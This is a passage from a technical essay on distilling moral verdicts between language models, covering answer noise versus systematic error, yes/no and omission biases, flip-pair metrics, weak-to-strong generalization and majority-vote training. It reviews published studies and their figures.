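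Moral cases invite both ambiguity and indifference. The man who tried to talk his girlfriend out of her Earl Grey might be "at fault" in the sense that he upset her, or in the sense that he should have kept quiet. If a model adopted one reading in 14 answers and the other in six, its verdicts would look contradictory but be consistent, because they would answer different questions. If Hosseini and colleagues had removed the option of choosing at random, a model with no preference between the two patients would have had to name one, and its choices would probably have looked like noise. They argue, though, that the models' preference for chance is itself a moral position, since the models also rated it unfair to decide by the patient's behaviour (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people).

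Whether a generator's verdicts vary because of noise or because it finds both verdicts defensible matters when they become training labels. Suppose a generator finds both defensible and clears the man in 55% of its answers. Under majority voting, the label is that he did nothing wrong, and the student may learn to give that verdict every time. The student is then more consistent than the generator, but only because it has acquired an opinion the generator did not have. If the test's reference answer also clears him, the student is credited with removing an error, although majority voting only amplified a slight lean that happened to match the reference. One way to check is to let the generator answer that the case can be read in two ways, or that either verdict is reasonable. If it consistently takes that option, the variation was not noise around a settled view.

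Graham and colleagues tried to exclude both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer, and let the models reply in their own words, including to say they had no preference. They sampled each model 20 times per question, had another model sort the replies into mutually incompatible positions, and took the entropy of the groups, this time without normalising it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, less than a third of the roughly 0.20 that one dissenting reply in 20 would give. On 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model, all 20 replies were compatible. They designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so they do not claim that these results prove the models coherent. The results do suggest that some of the variation in less careful tests comes from the questions.

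### Fine-tuning can add noise

The noise ceiling assumes that a student is no noisier than its generator, or at least that any extra noise works against the student. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can add a lot of noise. They tested several versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on material such as insecure computer code, ways to game a stated target, or politically slanted answers about economics. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while the version trained on insecure code took five incompatible ones. Across the 175 questions, the average entropy of the fine-tuned versions was 0.10 to 0.85 higher than that of the ordinary models.

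Some of this may be general damage, since the two least coherent versions also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test. Adding more written reasoning to the training answers reduced the incoherence but did not remove it. Mixing in ordinary training data restored the economics versions to the original level, but Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials and do not consider the result conclusive.

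A student trained only on moral verdicts is also a narrow fine-tune, though most of these models, unlike the student, learned from deliberately bad examples. The training by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made a small model's verdicts less sensitive to the order of the options, so extra noise is not inevitable. If it occurs, it can hide a real correction. Suppose a student's modal verdict is right on 90 of the 100 cases, ten more than the generator's, but the student gives that verdict only 70% of the time. Its single answers score 66 on average, 63 from the cases where its modal verdict is right and 3 from the other ten, which is slightly below the generator's 67.5.

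## Rewording the case: experiments that expose stable error

Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot show that its modal verdict is wrong, because a systematic bias affects every answer. If its modal verdicts on the two wordings in a flip pair contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The model is asked two questions: "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" Answering "no" to both is a contradiction, since you must do one or the other, and we can see the mistake without deciding what you owe your roommate. A single contradiction could be chance, because a model that tossed a coin for each answer would contradict itself on half of such pairs. The error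 is stable if "no" remains the most common answer to both questions when the model answers each of them many times.

### The pull towards "no" and towards doing nothing

The first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1). Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and here the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. In these, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, a preference psychologists call omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan,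 2025) reports that this bias appeared whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so respect for rules does not explain it.

When a dilemma asks whether to act, "no" means inaction, so a model that prefers inaction can't be distinguished from one that just prefers the word "no". In a second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues therefore compared logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The omission bias persisted, and most of the models also had a separate bias towards answering "no", which people did not have and which reversed the models' advice when the question was reversed. A third study, with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, gave the same results. In that study, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media.

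The preference for the existing course of action could be even larger. 404 Media reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

*OMIT the Action* (2026), a later paper on omission bias, objects that the evidence on moral dilemmas rests on 13 paired vignettes taken from studies of people and on models from only a few families. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports GPT-4o as an exception to the pull towards "no".

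Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One was only pretrained, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had both biases strongly. They conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chat. That seems right for Llama, but the study covers only one model family, and chatbot training combines many steps, any of which could be responsible.

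If they are right, the model a student is built from matters. A student built from a pretrained model may have no bias towards answering "no" until it learns one from its generator's verdicts, whereas a student that is already a chatbot may have the bias before distillation starts. Results from Centaur suggest that training on verdicts doesn't introduce this bias when the verdicts don't contain it.

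### Scoring a flip pair

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026), who is not the Huang of the sharpening theorems, investigated what in a question produces these mismatches. The study used 20 established dilemmas, on topics including sacrificial harm, redistribution and assisted dying. Each dilemma sets a course of action that follows from weighing costs and benefits against one that follows from a moral rule. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations that differed in how much they reasoned before answering, responded to 1.35 million separate requests at a temperature of 1.

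The basic measurement is the flip pair. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses a given course when "yes" is the answer that endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose we ask a model whether it approves of your leaving the call, and separately whether it opposes it. It says "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and "no" to the second 90% of the time, so p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.9. Its stance, z, is 0.3, on a scale from −1 (always against leaving) to 1 (always in favour). Its bias towards one answer, b, is −0.5, where the minus sign means a bias towards "no". The most common answer to each question is "no", so the model usually neither approves nor opposes.

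The value of b also gives a lower bound on the model's average error rate. If leaving is right, the model errs 60% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other, an average of 35%. If leaving is wrong, the average is 65%. In general, whichever answer is right, the model errs at least |b| of the time under its worse wording, so its average error rate over the two wordings is at least |b|/2, which is 25% here.

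### Word, position and verdict

In a yes-or-no question, "yes" is a word, it has a place on the page, and it affirms whatever the question proposes. Any of these could attract a model. Huang separated them by crossing the wordings. The first step was to print the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes", and compute b for each. Calling these values d₁ (yes first) and d₂ (no first),

position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2

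word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2

and the two add up to d₁, the mismatch that a conventional audit would find. But the word effect still mixes an attraction to the word "yes" with an attraction to affirming things. So Huang also replaced the words with neutral letters, varying which letter stood for which verdict, which verdict came first, and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". What remains after balancing letters and order is the verdict effect, a preference for affirming the question whatever it proposes.

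| Configuration | Mismatch, yes first | Word | Position | Verdict (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

A mismatch of −0.91 means that Sonnet's probabilities of answering "yes" to the "approve" and "oppose" questions add up to only 0.09 on average, when they should add up to 1, so it answers "no" to almost everything. When "no" is printed first, the mismatch calculated from the table is −0.49, because Sonnet also tends to choose the last option, which is now "yes". The verdict effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Some of Sonnet's and Haiku's answer sets were incomplete, so their exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

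Luna would pass the conventional audit. With letters as answer labels, however, it endorses a course of action 42 percentage points more often when a yes answer means endorsing it than when a yes answer means rejecting it. The effect appeared with every set of labels Huang tested this way, at all three levels of reasoning.

The most likely explanation for Luna's near-zero word effect is that a bias toward affirming and a bias toward the word "no" cancel. Huang describes the balanced audit as inverting the true picture, since it ranks Sonnet worst and Luna among the best. The consequence for distillation depends on the label format. If a developer collects only yes-or-no verdicts from Luna, the two biases largely cancel in the labels, at least on average over the dilemmas. If the developer uses lettered options instead, the labels will carry the full verdict effect.

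A possible objection to the measurement is that approving and opposing aren't quite opposites, so somebody with no opinion could honestly say "no" to both questions. But if that explained Sonnet's answers, we would expect Sonnet to tend to deny both propositions when the options have letters too, and Huang found no such tendency. It would explain Luna's tendency to affirm both even less. The roommate questions avoid the problem because leaving and staying are the only choices.

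The effects of option order and labels also vary, so a developer could not subtract a fixed correction for them. In the yes-or-no questions, both Gemini configurations leaned towards the first option, while every sizeable position effect among the Claude configurations was towards the last. Changing the labels could reverse a model's lean. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*, a news summary of a different study, reports a similar effect in dilemmas about self-driving cars, where labelling the options with letters instead of numbers could change which people a model chose to save.

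Reasoning before answering reduced the surface effects in some models but did not reliably remove them. Sonnet 4.5's mismatch moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect, but the word effect persisted. Luna's mismatch stayed at about −0.08 at every level of reasoning, while its verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Asking a model for more reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will do any. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 did none on 99.1% of calls.

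All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. Huang did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so some of the small effects are probably due to chance, though the effects of 0.70 and 0.42 are not. The study made more than a million requests, so each probability is precise for the dilemmas tested. But the main results cover only 18 dilemmas, all familiar ones that may have appeared in the models' training data.

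### Why the close cases matter most

A model with a strong view of a case will usually express it in any wording. To measure the strength of the view separately, Huang had each model rate how acceptable both courses were on numerical scales, with no yes-or-no answer, and took the difference as θ, which runs from −1 to 1. The binary answers then follow a curve with two parameters:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

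The parameter m measures how far the wording shifts the model, in units of θ. The parameter s measures how gradually the model's answers change as θ moves from one side to the other, so a model with a small s is decisive. Here are two invented cases for a model with m = 0.3.

| Case | s | p₊ | p₋ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (θ = 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Close (θ = 0.1) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
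| Clearer (θ = 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Clearer (θ = 0.5) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

As the model becomes more decisive, the wording effect nearly disappears on the clearer case, but on the close case, rewording almost always reverses the verdict. The wording alone decides the modal verdict when |θ| is below m, but not when it is above m.

For bare verdicts, lowering the sampling temperature changes this formula in the same way as lowering s, and training a student on majority votes has a similar effect. Averaging away noise therefore leaves m unchanged, but it hides the effect of wording on clear cases and exposes it on close ones. A student that passes a wording test on clear cases may be as susceptible to wording as its generator.

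Huang found three reasons for a small average effect. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still hardly moved, so it was robust to the choice of word. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fitted curve indicates two large pulls in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data could not show whether the choice of word affected it.

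### What varies decides what counts as noise

Suppose the reference verdict is to leave the call, and an answer scores 1 if it favours leaving and 0 otherwise. For the model with p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.9, the result of the error equation depends on how we collect the answers.

| Answers collected | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with "approve" | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.600 |
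| Only with "oppose" | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.350 |
| Wording drawn at random for each answer | 0.123 | 0.228 | 0.350 |

The last two rows have the same total error, but choosing the wording at random turns about 0.06 of it (exactly b²/4) from bias into noise, which repetition can remove. A large vote on the "approve" wording alone gives the wrong verdict because only 40% of the answers favour leaving, while a large vote over both wordings gives the right one because 65% do.

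Whether this is a wrong-majority case therefore depends on the set of wordings we sample from, called the sampling frame. If a share u of the answers comes from the "approve" wording, the proportion favouring leaving is 0.9 − 0.5u, so the majority verdict changes when u passes 0.8. Noise is the variation due to whatever the developer allows to vary, and the effects of everything held fixed count as systematic error. A claim that a student has corrected its generator's majority verdict means little unless we specify the wordings that produced the majority.

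Balancing works here because the pull towards "no" favours staying under one wording and leaving under the other. If the curve above is right and the shift m is equal in both directions, z has the same sign as θ, so a vote split equally between the wordings settles on the model's underlying view. If the shift is larger under one wording, part of the effect remains.

### Leanings that rewording cannot remove

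If a model's underlying view is wrong, averaging over wordings will only make that view clearer. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, ranked the dilemmas differently from most of the other models, and its ranking held across all the rating scales Huang used. A vote balanced over wordings would reproduce that ranking, but the ranking's consistency doesn't show whether it is mistaken.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measures leanings of this kind. It adapts the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people. Five of the scale's statements concern impartial beneficence (serving the greater good even when it requires personal sacrifice), and four concern instrumental harm (harming someone for the greater good). The benchmark expands the set tenfold with help from human experts and corrects for known biases in how models respond, so a model's score depends less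 on the phrasing of any one item. It then compares models with the general public and with professional philosophers of different moral schools.

A model that firmly rejects instrumental harm in every version of a case has a steady leaning. This leaning is a systematic error relative to utilitarian philosophers but correct relative to philosophers who forbid using people as a means. Repeating or rewording the question does not help us choose between those references.

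Omission bias raises the same difficulty. A pull towards the word "no" is a defect on any moral view, but many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it and would defend some preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues call the models' omission bias stronger than people's, but their reference is human behaviour, which has the bias too. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that correcting a cognitive bias presupposes a decision about which biases we want models to have, and suggests how well a bias performs in the world as an intuitive criterion. We can often check this in medicine or forecasting, but people disagree about what performing well would mean in a dilemma about assisted dying.

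A developer could average out omission bias by writing two versions of each case, one where the outcome follows from acting and one where the same outcome follows from not acting, and pooling the verdicts. But this treats the difference between acting and not acting as morally irrelevant, which a rule-based ethicist would reject. Pooling verdicts across different narrators also rests on a moral claim, that it doesn't matter who tells the story, and changing the narrator changed many verdicts in the audit by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. Print order is safe to randomise because nobody thinks it bears on right and wrong, but most other changes need an argument that they are morally irrelevant.

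### Collecting training verdicts in several wordings

Collecting training verdicts in varied wordings doesn't by itself protect the student from the generator's systematic errors. Suppose a developer asks the generator both questions about leaving the call and trains the student on the most common answer to each, which is "no" both times. One question contains "approve" and the other "oppose", so the student can easily tell them apart, fit both labels exactly and learn the contradiction. If the generator leans towards "no" on case after case, the cases share that error, and learning across them will reinforce it in the student.

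Before writing the labels, the developer has to translate each answer into the course of action it favours and take one vote per case over all the wordings. The developer then writes that verdict back as the label for each wording. With ten answers per wording, about four of the "approve" answers and nine of the "oppose" answers favour leaving, or 13 of 20. The labels become "yes, I approve" and "no, I don't oppose". Every case now contributes one "yes" and one "no", so the data don't favour either word. This takes the same number of answers as sampling the "approve" wording alone 20 times, which would probably have produced the wrong label. A student trained this way can beat the generator's majority under the "approve" wording without correcting anything that a wording-balanced vote of the generator would get wrong.

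The wordings to balance depend on the generator and the answer format. For yes-or-no labels, the developer should vary the direction of the question and the printed order. For lettered options, the developer should also vary which letter stands for which verdict. Balancing "approve" against "oppose" cancels a verdict effect like Luna's even if the developer never measures it, because a "yes" favours opposite courses in the two questions. When the pooled vote is nearly tied, the wording produced the answers and the case has no usable label. This would happen if the generator answered "no" to both questions nine times in ten.

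Another option is to let the generator state its decision in its own words and have a second model record which course it chose. In Huang's test, two judge models classified 97.5% of 23,035 free replies as committing to a course, and they never assigned opposite verdicts to a reply that both classified this way. The recorded verdicts correlated at a median of 0.87 with the ratings, and equally well with the balanced yes-or-no answers. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, by contrast, human annotators often disagreed about what a free reply meant, possibly because the Reddit stories left the model free to give advice to everyone involved, while Huang's prompts named two courses of action and asked for a decision. Free text therefore seems a good source of labels for cases with two definite options. For a case like the man and the tea, the developer would probably have to specify the possible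 verdicts first.

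## Training experiments: random errors, shared errors and moral verdicts

A developer who has collected labels, in one wording or several, usually can't tell which are wrong. Researchers can design experiments in which they know. They hide the correct answers from the student and use them afterwards to score it, or they plant errors of a known kind among correct labels and check which ones the student copies. Most of these experiments use mathematics, science questions, charts or standard language tasks, where nobody disputes the answers.

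### Strong students of weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a small model could usefully train a much larger one. They meant this as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The tasks were 22 public language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, a collection of chess puzzles, and comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two ChatGPT replies.

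For each language task they split the data in half. They fine-tuned the small model on the correct answers to one half and recorded its predictions on the other half. The large model then learned from those predictions alone. As a ceiling, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

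If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess they recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On preferences between ChatGPT replies, they usually recovered about 10%.

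These gains count as corrections under the majority-verdict test, because the supervisors' labels had no sampling noise for the students to average away. On the language tasks, the supervisor was a classifier that gives a question the same two probabilities every time, so its accuracy is already the accuracy of its most probable verdict. In chess, Burns and colleagues used greedy decoding to get the supervisor's moves, which also leaves no random variation. The students could therefore beat their supervisors only on questions the supervisors got wrong every time.

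The better judgment probably came mostly from the students' pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor only needs to bring out abilities the strong model already has, not teach it new ones. They also warn that this may be artificially easy because the pretraining data include a great deal of human work on such tasks. In chess, some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had reduced their ability. In most moral distillation, the generator is larger than the student, and a smaller student has less hidden ability to bring out.

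The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that made no mistakes would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right, and the students often agreed noticeably more than that. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. When the supervisor was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its best point raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training a strong student on weak labels for too long, based on theoretical bounds on the student's error.

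Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by changing the training loss:

loss = (1 − α) × (penalty for departing from the supervisor's label) + α × (penalty for departing from the student's own current verdict)

The second term increases the student's confidence in its own verdict, even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse.

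They set the threshold so that exactly half the verdicts in each batch were "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. For unbalanced data, they recommend taking the proportion of "yes" verdicts from the supervisor's predictions. If the supervisor is a generator that blames people too readily, that proportion would pass its severity on to the student, even if the student corrected it on particular cases.

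### Equal error rates, different errors

The supervisors in these experiments made the mistakes that small models naturally make. Burns and colleagues also introduced errors deliberately to test how much the kind of mistake matters. They froze a mid-sized model and trained linear classifiers on its internal representation of each question in a science dataset. The supervisor received only some of the features in that representation and the student received more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student copied the supervisor's errors and was only slightly more accurate. They then made new labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random, and the student became substantially more accurate than the labels.

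A third test combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. A student trained on these labels came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, because it averaged away the random errors but kept the supervisor's own. The student was much more accurate than the noisy labels but showed almost no improvement over the original supervisor.

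Burns and colleagues repeated the exercise with full fine-tuning on the language tasks, giving every set of labels the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They placed the errors differently in each set: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on the questions that a strong model trained on correct answers was least sure of, or on those it got right most confidently. They report that results "can vary wildly" between sets. Students quickly learned errors placed on the longest questions, but often improved throughout training when the errors were random.

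In the extreme version, the question included the supervisor's verdict, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks, and the modified loss recovered about 5% instead of 80%. If a moral generator sides with whoever tells the story, its errors are similarly easy for a student to copy, because the narrator is identifiable in every case.

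Discarding doubtful labels did not help much. When Burns and colleagues trained only on the 5% to 20% of examples where the supervisor was most confident, the students improved if the labels were about 60% accurate, but not if they were 70% or 80% accurate.

### Why random flips leave the direction of learning unchanged

These experiments show that students handle random errors well, but they don't explain why. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by Dylan P. Wilson and two co-authors, gives a reason, based on reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model answers each problem 16 times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0. The gold reward gives 1 to answers that match the reference, while the majority reward gives 1 to answers that match the model's most common answer. Under both rewards, an answer's effect on training depends on how far its reward is above or below the average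 of the 16.

The rewards on one problem determine a gradient, which is a small proposed change to all of the model's weights. A training step adds up the gradients of a whole batch of problems and moves the weights in the direction of the sum. Suppose somebody flips each gold reward r, independently, with probability ε. The expected reward becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε

The constant ε is the same for all 16 answers, so subtracting their average removes it and leaves the original gradient multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected step is 40% as long and points in the same direction. The expected step shrinks to zero only at ε = 0.5. The flips also add random noise, but it is independent from one problem to the next and largely cancels in a big batch.

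To see what happens when the errors are related, Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of rewards by a rule. They marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, so the errors on every problem favoured brevity. They then measured the cosine between the resulting update and the gold one, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model:

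| Rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values above 1 are estimation error. Even two gold updates computed on different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. The researchers therefore corrected for the limited number of problems, and this correction can overshoot. The estimate for 30% random flips was too unstable for a confidence interval. The same contrast appeared in the other models they tested. But they did not train any model on the flipped rewards, so the table shows only the direction training would initially take.

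Their explanation rests on how gradients add up. Gradients that have nothing in common partly cancel, and the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Gradients that share a direction reinforce each other, and the length of their sum grows in proportion to their number once there are enough of them. Let ε now be the share of cases in a batch of B whose label is wrong, a the average alignment between the errors on two such cases, and c the average alignment between the correct gradients of two cases. (Alignment is 0 for unrelated gradients and 1 for identical ones.) Misdirection is the part of the update at right angles to the correct one, as a fraction of the correct update's length. If errors and correct gradients are about the same size,

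misdirection² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)a] / [1 + (B − 1)c]

When a is zero, this shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. When a is positive, it settles at ε√(a/c), and no batch size can bring it lower. With 30% of the labels wrong and c = 0.02, close to the value that Wilson and colleagues measured on problems where a somewhat larger Qwen model's majority was right, the formula gives:

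| Cases in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors (a = 0) | Misdirection, shared errors (a = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In a batch of 16, unrelated errors and shared errors do about equal damage. In the largest batch, the unrelated errors hardly matter, but the shared errors still turn the update about 17 degrees away from the correct direction.

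Majority votes made unrelated errors, at least in mathematics. In the larger Qwen model, the errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned with one another than the correct gradients were, and no more aligned than a random reward would produce. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the model's first training batch, but the update computed from majority labels still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them. Almost all of that improvement came from the labels on other problems.

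Moral verdicts could behave differently, because a yes-or-no case has only one wrong answer. When the majority label is wrong, answers that deserve 1 get 0 and answers that deserve 0 get 1, so after we subtract the average, the case contributes the negative of its correct gradient. If these cases are a random sample of all cases, they only shorten the step, as random flips do. If the narrator was at fault in most of them, their correct gradients share a component that pushes the model to stop siding with the narrator, and the majority labels reverse that push.

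### Training on a model's own majorities

Wilson and colleagues also ran the training twice, once with gold rewards and once with majority rewards, on the same problems in the same order. They tested the models before training and after 20 steps on 500 mathematics problems outside the training set, scoring both single answers and the majority answer out of 64.

| Reward used in training | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Gain in accuracy of a 64-answer vote |
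|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Gold | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer did nearly as well on single-answer accuracy as rewarding it for correct answers. But rewarding correct answers improved majority-vote accuracy almost four times as much. Rewarding majority answers mostly made the model's existing answers more consistent.

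Training on majority rewards also corrected some wrong majorities. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority at the start, and 13 of those (20%) had a right one after training. Only 3 of the 68 right majorities became wrong. To estimate how often a majority changes by chance, the trained model's 64 answers were split into two halves, and the majority went from wrong to right between halves in 7% of cases. That estimate is, if anything, too high, because majorities of 32 answers are less stable than majorities of 64. The model never trained on these problems, so the corrections must have come from what it learned on others. But this was one run with one small model, and Qwen models are known to improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness.

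In a separate test in the same study, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the partly trained model's answers with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These labels were nearly as accurate as those from the model's current answers, with a correct majority on 33% of problems compared with 35%. Yet the update they produced moved only 63% as far in the right direction as the gold update, compared with 98% for the current labels. This is a concern for ordinary distillation, where the labels always come from a fixed generator, either another model or the student before training.

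The same idea made a model less accurate on charts. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* drew each dataset in eight visual styles, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, the same question about all eight pictures, and used its most common answer as the training label. The 250 training questions covered bar, line and scatter charts, and the 100 test questions covered pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. In all five runs, the accuracy of the eight-picture vote on the held-out types fell, by 10 to 27 points, while agreement between the eight answers rose. The vote's accuracy also fell on the training types, by 4 to 21 points. Where the original majority was wrong, as it often was on scatter charts, training made the model more confident in the wrong answer.

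Majority labels helped a little in mathematics but did much harm on charts, and the difference may come from how the labels were produced and reused. The chart labels came from the model before training, and the model went through the same 250 questions three times. The mathematics model saw 256 problems at each step and earned its rewards from its latest answers. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when training returns to the same problems repeatedly, and even in their own short run the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated ones would. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in model, task and training method. The chart researchers also cite an earlier study in which a similar method improved results on nine benchmarks of natural images.

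They add a theoretical argument about when agreement is a safe guide. If a model's wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, no single one can win a large majority, so a large majority is a sign of a right answer. If the leading wrong answer never gets more than half of the wrong answers, it can never get more than half of all answers, so any majority above one half must be right. When the majority was wrong on the charts, the leading wrong answer typically held two thirds to three quarters of the wrong answers. A yes-or-no moral case has only one possible wrong answer, so no level of agreement guarantees that the majority is right.

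### One generator answer or several

Developers who can afford it may collect several answers per case from the generator. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, studied how much this helps. For students that learn by linear regression, they prove that the expected squared error against the true answers has three parts. Averaging k independent generator answers per case divides one of them by k:

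student's error = generator's fixed error + (generator's noise × t)/k + randomness in the true answers

Here t depends on the training and test cases. If the three parts are 4, 6 and 1, the student's error is 11 with one answer per case, 7 with three and 6.2 with five. Adding more answers never brings it below 5.

Cui and Pei then distilled GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, into a smaller version of itself on biomedical questions. They measured how similar in meaning the students' answers were to the reference answers, on a scale where 1 is identical. Students trained on one generator answer per question scored 0.319. Training on five answers raised this to 0.353, and two methods of combining the five raised it to 0.365. Using more answers did not reduce the variation in scores among independently trained students, although the theory for simpler models predicts that it should. Cui and Pei also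 found that small random changes to a language model's starting weights could lead to quite different students.

Cui and Pei's main comparison has no score for GPT-2 itself, so it shows that less noisy labels make a better student but not whether any student outperformed its generator. They use "systematic noise" to mean variation that distillation adds, which is the opposite of a systematic error in the generator's answers. Their measure of this noise fell from 0.173 to 0.136 with five averaged answers, but it doesn't measure shared mistakes.

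### Shared errors in smaller students

Distillation usually runs from a large model to a small one, the reverse of the weak-to-strong study. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested what this does to shared errors, using models that rely on shortcuts. In one of their image datasets, most photographs of water birds have water behind them, so a model can score well by using the background. Their "spurious gap" is the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary test examples and its accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. Their generators included some trained with methods meant to remove shortcuts.

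The students generally relied on shortcuts more than their generators did. A larger generator did not reliably help, and for one very small student it widened the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the students' size without a generator, and these were less accurate on ordinary examples but about as accurate on difficult ones. The generator's help therefore raised the score that developers usually look at but did not reduce the shared error.

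Some students correctly classified difficult examples that their generators got wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest that students may pick up additional patterns during distillation, but offer no way to predict when this will happen. Both models in these tests were classifiers or close to it, so sampling is unlikely to explain the students' extra correct answers.

### Moral verdicts

No published study of moral distillation seems to have separated the gains due to noise reduction from those due to correcting systematic error. Several have trained models on other models' moral verdicts, but in each the comparison needed to separate the two is missing or hidden.

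The oldest well-known example is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Researchers gave a language model two possible replies to a request and a written principle, such as preferring the less harmful reply, and asked which reply was better. They drew the principle at random from a set of 16 for each comparison. They then trained a second model to predict the probabilities the first model gave the two replies, and used the second model's scores as the reward when training the assistant. They found that training on the probabilities worked better than training on the chosen reply alone, and that using many principles made the scoring model more robust.

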